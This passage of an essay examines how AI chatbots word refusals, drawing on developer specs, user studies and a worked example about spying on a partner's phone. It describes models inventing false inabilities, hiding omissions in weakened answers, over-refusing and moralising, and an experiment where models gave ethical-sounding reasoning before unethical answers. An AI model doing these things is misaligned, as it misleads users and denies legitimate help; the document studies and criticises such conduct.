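All these attempts to get the refused help count as circumvention, but not all of them are a problem. The man who mentioned alcohol could have replied that he was only talking about getting older. That would have corrected a misunderstanding, and a good system should make such corrections easy. He suggested that a chatbot could say what it thought he meant and ask whether it was right. Someone who wants help hurting another person may also reword a request, and a good system should then continue to refuse.

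Kireyev's categories describe what users did, not whether their requests were legitimate. The rewording category includes both honest and dishonest explanations, with no separate count of users who added context. Escalation isn't a reliable sign of harmful intent either, because a user may lose their temper over a harmless question or stay polite while asking a harmful one. Many users who try again probably have harmless requests, since OpenAI's tool flagged only 30 per cent of the prompts behind Pasch's ethical refusals. But a prompt the tool doesn't flag may still be harmful, so this figure doesn't give an exact proportion.

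For the same reason, a change in the total number of retries is hard to interpret. Suppose a company rewrites its refusals and the share of users who try again falls from 10 to 6 per cent. The new wording has made the system safer if the users who no longer retry wanted to harm someone, but it has made over-refusal worse if they had legitimate questions and felt too embarrassed to explain. Kireyev treats a lost message mainly as a problem for the operator, but warns that operators should not pursue engagement alone, because some refusals prevent harm.

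### Whether wording changes what users do

No study appears to have shown that the style of a refusal changes how often legitimate users clarify their requests, or how often other users seek harmful help. The closest evidence is a comparison of short and long refusals in two of Kireyev's samples. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that the user sends another message, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

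| Model | Short refusals | Long refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −16.6 (−25.2 to −8.0) | −9.6 (−14.6 to −4.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14.3 (−1.6 to +30.2) | −0.3 (−12.0 to +11.4) |

With GPT-4 Turbo, more people seemed to leave after short refusals than after long ones, but the intervals overlap. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimates suggest that more people wrote again after short refusals, though either figure could be due to chance. Kireyev traces much of the extra activity in that sample to a group of users who kept retrying. The models also determined the length of each refusal, so the longer ones may have answered different kinds of request. Kireyev says the method doesn't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the wording.

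A company with its own chatbot could test how the wording of a refusal affects users by varying it at random. Kireyev points out that an experiment on whether to refuse is hard to justify, because the company would have to answer some risky prompts on purpose. An experiment on wording avoids this problem, since the model refuses in every version. The company could compare, for example, a bare refusal, one with a neutral reason and one that criticises the request.

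Reviewers who didn't know which version a user had seen would judge whether the original request was legitimate. The company would also have to follow users into new chats, since so many leave the first one. It could then report how many people with legitimate requests eventually got help and how many harmful requests eventually succeeded. A wording that raised the first number without raising the second would be a clear improvement. If it raised both, the company would have to weigh the help against the harm.

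## Developers' rules for refusals and the limits honesty sets on politeness

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to choose their wording on other grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively, describing how they want their models to behave. Only a small part of each document is about refusals, but both also set rules against lying that are stricter than the ones most people follow when they turn down a dinner invitation.

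### What OpenAI asks for

In the first edition of the Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI asked for refusals that were brief and never preachy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that edition, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its defaults. The February 2025 edition recommended a neutral refusal, typically a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, with no reason given. OpenAI worried that an explanation could sound patronising or reveal confidential instructions from the business running the chatbot. GPT-4o's stock sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", fits this advice almost exactly. But GPT-4o came out before the February 2025 edition, so OpenAI may partly have been writing down a habit its models already had.

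This advice drops the reason, which people usually give when they refuse, and keeps the apology, even though apologizing seems to do little to reduce hurt.

In September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI switched its refusal style to safe completion, the approach behind GPT-5, and expected this to make replies more helpful and transparent. It also changed the rest of its Model Spec to match. In February 2025 OpenAI had written that some harmful instructions require "refusal or extra caution", and by October it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion".

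In the counts by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.3 apologised far less often than GPT-4o and offered far more alternatives, but it also criticised the request much more often. The first edition had warned against preachiness, and a model that explains itself has more opportunities to preach. Much else about the models changed in the same period as the rule, so the new rule may not have caused these differences.

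Two later additions also affect refusals. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should offer these users safer alternatives and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.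 OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and a model's style should now adapt to what people prefer.

OpenAI's release note on this edition doesn't mention refusals, so the wording of refusals has to follow largely from the five values. That may work well in easy cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. Such conflicts are common in refusals, because the kindest wording is often not the most honest. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed references to kindness and love of humanity along with the style guidance, since neither is merely a matter of style.

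### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles for choosing between two possible answers. Some favoured the more ethical answer as long as it didn't sound preachy or condemnatory. Anthropic's much longer constitution, published in January 2026, explains the company's reasoning and describes a character as well as rules. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast between this constitution and OpenAI's Spec, which consists mainly of principles for action.

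In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic lists unrequested lecturing or moralising and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the familiar signs of an over-cautious model. Claude doesn't always have to give a reason for declining, but it must be open about declining. It may help with only part of a task, but it may not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best, which Anthropic classes as dishonest. Businesses can restrict what Claude does in their products, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

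The constitution also rules out white lies, including those most people tell about a disappointing present. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude can phrase things gently, but it should not mislead anyone to spare their feelings.

The next table compares these rules with the human habits that linguists have recorded.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | People |
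|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a reason | Usually not, in early 2025; encouraged since the move to safe completion | Optional | In about three quarters of everyday refusals |
| Moralising | "Never preachy" from the first edition | A sign of over-caution | Uncommon with ordinary requests |
| Admitting that help is withheld | Required by the rules on honesty | Required | Often left for the listener to infer |
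| Pointing elsewhere | Part of safe completion | Users should learn what they need to seek elsewhere | Common but optional |

Both companies' rules most resemble human habits in how they treat moralising, and differ most on openly admitting a refusal. People can hint at a refusal because the listener usually shares their conventions and can see the speaker's face.

Models don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their own developers' published principles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best overall, averaging 84 per cent on Anthropic's principles, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's. But OpenAI's models were better at avoiding judgemental refusals. Li and colleagues also found this weakness in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which criticised most of the requests it refused. A high average can therefore hide a failure on the principle that matters most to someone who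 has just been refused. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and the company accepts that its models do not yet follow it fully.

### "I can't" and "I won't"

Human tact depends heavily on small untruths. Turnbull and Saxton's students said they couldn't take part far more often than they admitted they didn't want to. Should a model be allowed to make the same excuse?

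In English, "can't" can mean "not allowed to" as well as "unable to." A lawyer who says "I can't discuss my clients" is physically able to discuss them, and everyone understands that a rule forbids it. Likewise, when a chatbot says "I can't help you blackmail your colleague," users won't think it lacks the ability, so the sentence doesn't mislead them.

A chatbot that says "I can't tell you who is in this photograph" may be unable to recognise the person, or its developer may have forbidden it to identify people. A user who assumes it is unable may upload sharper photographs and get the same answer each time. Whether "I can't" is honest therefore depends on how the user is likely to understand it.

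In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should never refuse an order without giving a reason, partly because people need the reason to judge whether they can override the refusal. The table lists their proposals, with examples based mostly on theirs.

| Why the machine refuses | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
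| The task is impossible | A robot with an empty battery is asked to fetch a sandwich | No |
| It would endanger the user | The user knows the risk and accepts it | Yes |
| It would endanger others | An industrial robot could injure nearby workers | No |
| It would damage the machine | A taxi is told to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | An assistant is told to send phishing emails | Yes |
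| It is inefficient | Another robot is already due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal only if the user has the authority to do so and accepts liability for the result. For ethical and legal objections, they also want a structured dialogue before the machine complies.

This goes further than a chatbot company could reasonably go. Recipients of phishing emails haven't agreed to let the sender accept liability on their behalf, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places the company's firmest safety boundaries above anything a user asks for. But the table is useful for choosing wording, because "I can't" hides whether the user can remove the obstacle. The owner of the robot with the empty battery can charge it, while the person with the phishing campaign can only give up or go elsewhere.

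"I won't" removes the ambiguity, but it sounds personal, and it is the form people avoid most. "I don't identify people from photographs" may be better. It states a principle, like "I don't lend my car", so the user can tell that a sharper photograph won't help.

### Invented excuses

An invented inability is harder to defend. A chatbot that can read a document but claims it can't open the file is lying, even if it means to be kind. People usually get away with such lies because others rarely check. A neighbour who falsely says her car won't start is caught only if someone sees her driving it soon afterwards. A chatbot's excuse is much easier to expose, because the user can ask again in a new conversation or talk to someone who got an answer.

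The excuse may also do more damage if the user believes it. Someone who wrongly concludes that a chatbot can't read contracts will stop using it for contracts, including the ones it would have read. Attribution theory predicts that people will take such an excuse well, so a test based on users' first reactions would probably reward this kind of lie.

*AI Could Turn People Down a Lot Better Than It Does*, a forum post about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes what can happen when users don't believe the excuse. The writer complains that these models called requests "outside my capability" when they could fulfil them, and compares the models to staff at an American driving-licence office. After an official told the writer to retake the driving test because of ten years spent abroad, the writer went to another office and didn't mention the ten years. Friends who heard the story approved. The writer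 argues that evasive refusals teach users to get around safety rules in the same way, and that models should openly offer the nearest thing they can do. The post explains how false excuses could lead to more circumvention than honest refusals do, but it is one person's opinion about old models, and chat logs don't show whether this happens.

A model may also give a false reason without any instruction to do so. Magnus and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user asked Llama 3.1 70B for links to its sources. It declined and, when asked why, said that links could infringe copyright or look like an endorsement. When the user objected that this made no sense, Llama said that its training data contained no links, that it had instructions not to provide them, and that it shouldn't have mentioned copyright.

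The final explanation may have been no more accurate than the first, because a model can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one. Besides forbidding deliberate lies, developers would therefore have to train models to give only reasons they have grounds for, and to say "I don't know why I'm not able to provide links" when they have none.

### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Llama apologised in all three replies, but Magnus and colleagues argue that none of these could have been a real apology. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the categorical apology, the most serious kind. Its twelve features include accepting responsibility, feeling something like sorrow or guilt, and committing not to repeat the wrong. A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded apology to callers for a delay, is at the other extreme.

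Many human apologies fall short of the ideal, so falling short doesn't show that an apology is fake. Magnus and colleagues therefore add two arguments. The linguistic one is that apologising is an act rather than a report of fact, and that it requires first-person attitudes chatbots don't have, even if they have something like beliefs about the world. The moral one is that an apology repairs a relationship because the speaker has recognised a wrong and can decide to act differently. A chatbot may apologise to anyone who complains, justifiably or not, and may have forgotten it by the next conversation.

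They also consider a defence based on make-believe. When a friend tells you to look up from Orion's belt, neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky, but the pretence helps you find a star. Treating a chatbot's statements as assertions may be similarly useful, because it can lead the user to facts about the world. But pretending that a chatbot has apologised leads only to more pretending about its feelings.

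In a refusal, "I'm sorry" often marks the answer as unwelcome rather than apologising for a wrong. A shopkeeper who says "I'm sorry, we're closed" has done nothing wrong and isn't claiming to feel guilty. *Mōshiwake gozaimasen* has the same function in a Japanese business refusal. Magnus and colleagues allow that rote apologies may have some social value as rituals of politeness, and a ritual doesn't deceive people who recognise it as one.

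A second reply draws on their own concession that an apology could be informative if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Users could then learn something about the world from the apology, which they could not under the make-believe defence. GPT-4o apologised in nearly every refusal, so its apologies gave users no such information. If a model apologised only when it had misread a harmless request, users could infer from the apology that the earlier refusal was a mistake.

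These replies justify the short, conventional "sorry" but not the emotional version. "I'm so sorry, I know how much this means to you" claims a feeling and an understanding that the model may not have, and users are more likely to take a detailed apology literally. "Unfortunately" also signals bad news, without making a claim about anyone's feelings. When the model has made a mistake, it can provide the useful part of an apology by saying "I misread your question; here is the answer."

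### Answers that hide what is missing

Users rate partial compliance well above other refusals, but it is the hardest of these devices to reconcile with the developers' rules. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the February 2025 Spec's principle that a model should not lie, "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context". Anthropic similarly bans passing off weakened answers as full ones.

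Every answer omits something, so an omission misleads only if the user would reasonably assume that nothing was left out. Suppose a chatbot writes two paragraphs about the fuel, the oxidiser and the metal salts that give fireworks their colours. That is a complete and honest reply to "What's in a firework?" If the user had asked for the exact quantities in a particular firework, the same two paragraphs would look like the chatbot's best attempt, and the user could waste an hour rephrasing the question. The chatbot could prevent this by adding, "I've left out the quantities because mixing these at home is dangerous."

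Disclosing an omission tells a would-be bomb-maker little about what to look for, because a person who asked for quantities already knows that the reply didn't contain any. Hiding the omission mostly misleads users who don't know enough to notice the gap. These users also have the most to lose, such as a small-business owner who follows an incomplete list of security measures.

So safe completion is compatible with honesty as long as the model states what it left out. OpenAI expected the method to make replies more transparent, but rewarding safe and helpful answers doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will do this. Developers would have to reward that disclosure separately.

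### Refusing to explain

Slavkovik and colleagues want every refusal to come with a reason, but giving a reason can sometimes do harm. If someone describes a method for making a toxic gas and asks what is wrong with it, "I can't say, because the third step is the one that matters" gives away most of the answer. Explaining which phrase set off a safety rule can likewise show the user which phrase to change. Human institutions have the same problem. In Britain, a bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering can commit an offence by telling the customer about the report.

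A chatbot can withhold its reason for refusing without deceiving the user. A user who reads "I won't go into this, and I can't explain why" knows that something is missing and can ask a professional, complain or look elsewhere. If the chatbot instead claims that the method the user asked about doesn't exist, the user has a false belief and no reason to question it. Anthropic's rule similarly requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, though not always why.

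Silence only protects a secret if the chatbot is consistent about it. If it corrects wrong guesses about a dangerous process but declines to comment on right ones, a user can work through the possibilities and treat each refusal to comment as confirmation. The chatbot would have to decline to comment on every guess, including the silly ones, which will sometimes mean refusing a student who is merely confused. That is a good reason to keep unexplained refusals to a small number of dangerous subjects. For most requests it refuses, such as one for a colleague's home address, the chatbot can explain why without revealing what it is withholding.

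### An experiment in favour of condemnation

Both companies tell their models not to moralise, but a 2024 experiment found an advantage in moralising. In *Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models*, Florin Pop and colleagues gave language models semi-realistic role-playing exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour and asked them to write out their reasoning before answering. Some models stopped giving reasons, or gave ethical-sounding reasons and then an unethical answer. Pop and colleagues call both behaviours reason-based deception.

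They then compared how polite refusals and explicit rebuttals, which openly condemn the request, affect what a model writes later in the same conversation. Rebuttals were significantly better at preventing further harmful output and almost eliminated the deceptive reasoning.

One plausible explanation is that a model generates each reply as a continuation of the conversation, including its own earlier turns. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" commits it to very little, while "This would hurt people and I won't take part" sets a position that the next reply has to fit. The robot experiments suggested something similar about human observers, who took a robot's question as a sign that it might be willing to do what it was asked.

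The result concerns what the model did next, so it isn't evidence about whether condemnation deters users. It also doesn't show that the condemnation was responsible, because a rebuttal is firmer than a polite refusal and usually contains a reason. A refusal such as "I won't help with this, because it could get someone hurt" is firm and gives a reason without criticising the user, and it might work just as well.

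The experiment is also old for this field. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model of that period, from ChatGPT in February 2026. The more recent studies of refusal wording are about other questions. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with current models, and add a firm but neutral refusal, before a developer could rely on the result.

Even if the advantage proved real, a developer might not have to show users the condemnation. Many current models reason before they answer, so a model could state its objection firmly in that reasoning, where it would influence later turns, and write a neutral refusal in the reply. This too would need testing, since some systems discard the reasoning between turns.

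### Five ways to refuse one request

Suppose a user writes, "My girlfriend's phone is locked. How can I read her messages without her finding out?" This is a clear case for refusal. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy as an example of what the company's models should not provide. The table compares five invented replies.

| Reply | Clarity | Threat to the user's face | Truth | Usefulness |
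|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare: "I can't help with that." | Clear that it is a refusal, but not what "that" covers | Moderate | True if "can't" means a rule | None |
| Apologetic: "I'm so sorry. I really wish I could help, but I'm afraid I can't." | Same as the bare reply | Low | Claims a doubtful wish | None |
| Moralising: "Spying on your girlfriend is a betrayal. You should respect her privacy." | Leaves the refusal to be inferred | High | Defensible, but assumes the worst | Little |
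| False excuse: "I don't know anything about phone locks." | Clear but misleading | Very low | False | Negative |
| Open redirection: "I won't help you read her messages without her knowing, because they're private. If something is worrying you, I can help you think through what to do." | Clear about what is refused and why | Moderate | True | Some |

The false excuse protects face best but does worst on every other criterion. The user can expose it by asking how phone locks work, which the chatbot would readily explain in another context. If he believes the excuse, he learns only that he needs a better-informed helper, and he might buy spyware.

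The apologetic reply has a similar but milder fault. A chatbot that says it wishes it could help sounds as if it agrees with him and is held back by some outside obstacle, which invites him to suggest a way round it. "I really wish I could" is harmless from a friend who can't come to dinner, but here it implies that reading her messages would be fine if the rules allowed it.

The user may well know already that his girlfriend would object, since he asked how to avoid being found out. In that case the moralising reply makes him lose face without teaching him anything, even though most people would agree with it and some would think he deserves it. The October 2026 Model Spec allows a gentler reply. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI suggests that a model can point out consequences a user may have overlooked, such as later regretting an angry email, as long as it leaves the decision to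 the user. A chatbot could usefully mention that getting into someone else's phone is illegal in many places, without commenting on his character. It would still refuse to help, because he can't give up his girlfriend's privacy on her behalf.

The redirection is less gentle than some replies, because it states the refusal openly and "I won't" is blunter than most people would be. But he can see from the words "without her knowing" exactly where the limit is. If the chatbot has misunderstood and she has asked him to recover her messages from a broken phone, he can correct it in one sentence. After "I can't help with that", he wouldn't know what to correct.

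The offer also has to be open enough to suit people in different situations. "I can help you talk to her about it" is sensible advice for a jealous boyfriend, but it could be dangerous for someone who is afraid of a violent partner and wants evidence of threats. "I can help you think through what to do" doesn't assume either situation, and it gives a frightened user room to explain without the chatbot suggesting that anything is wrong with them.
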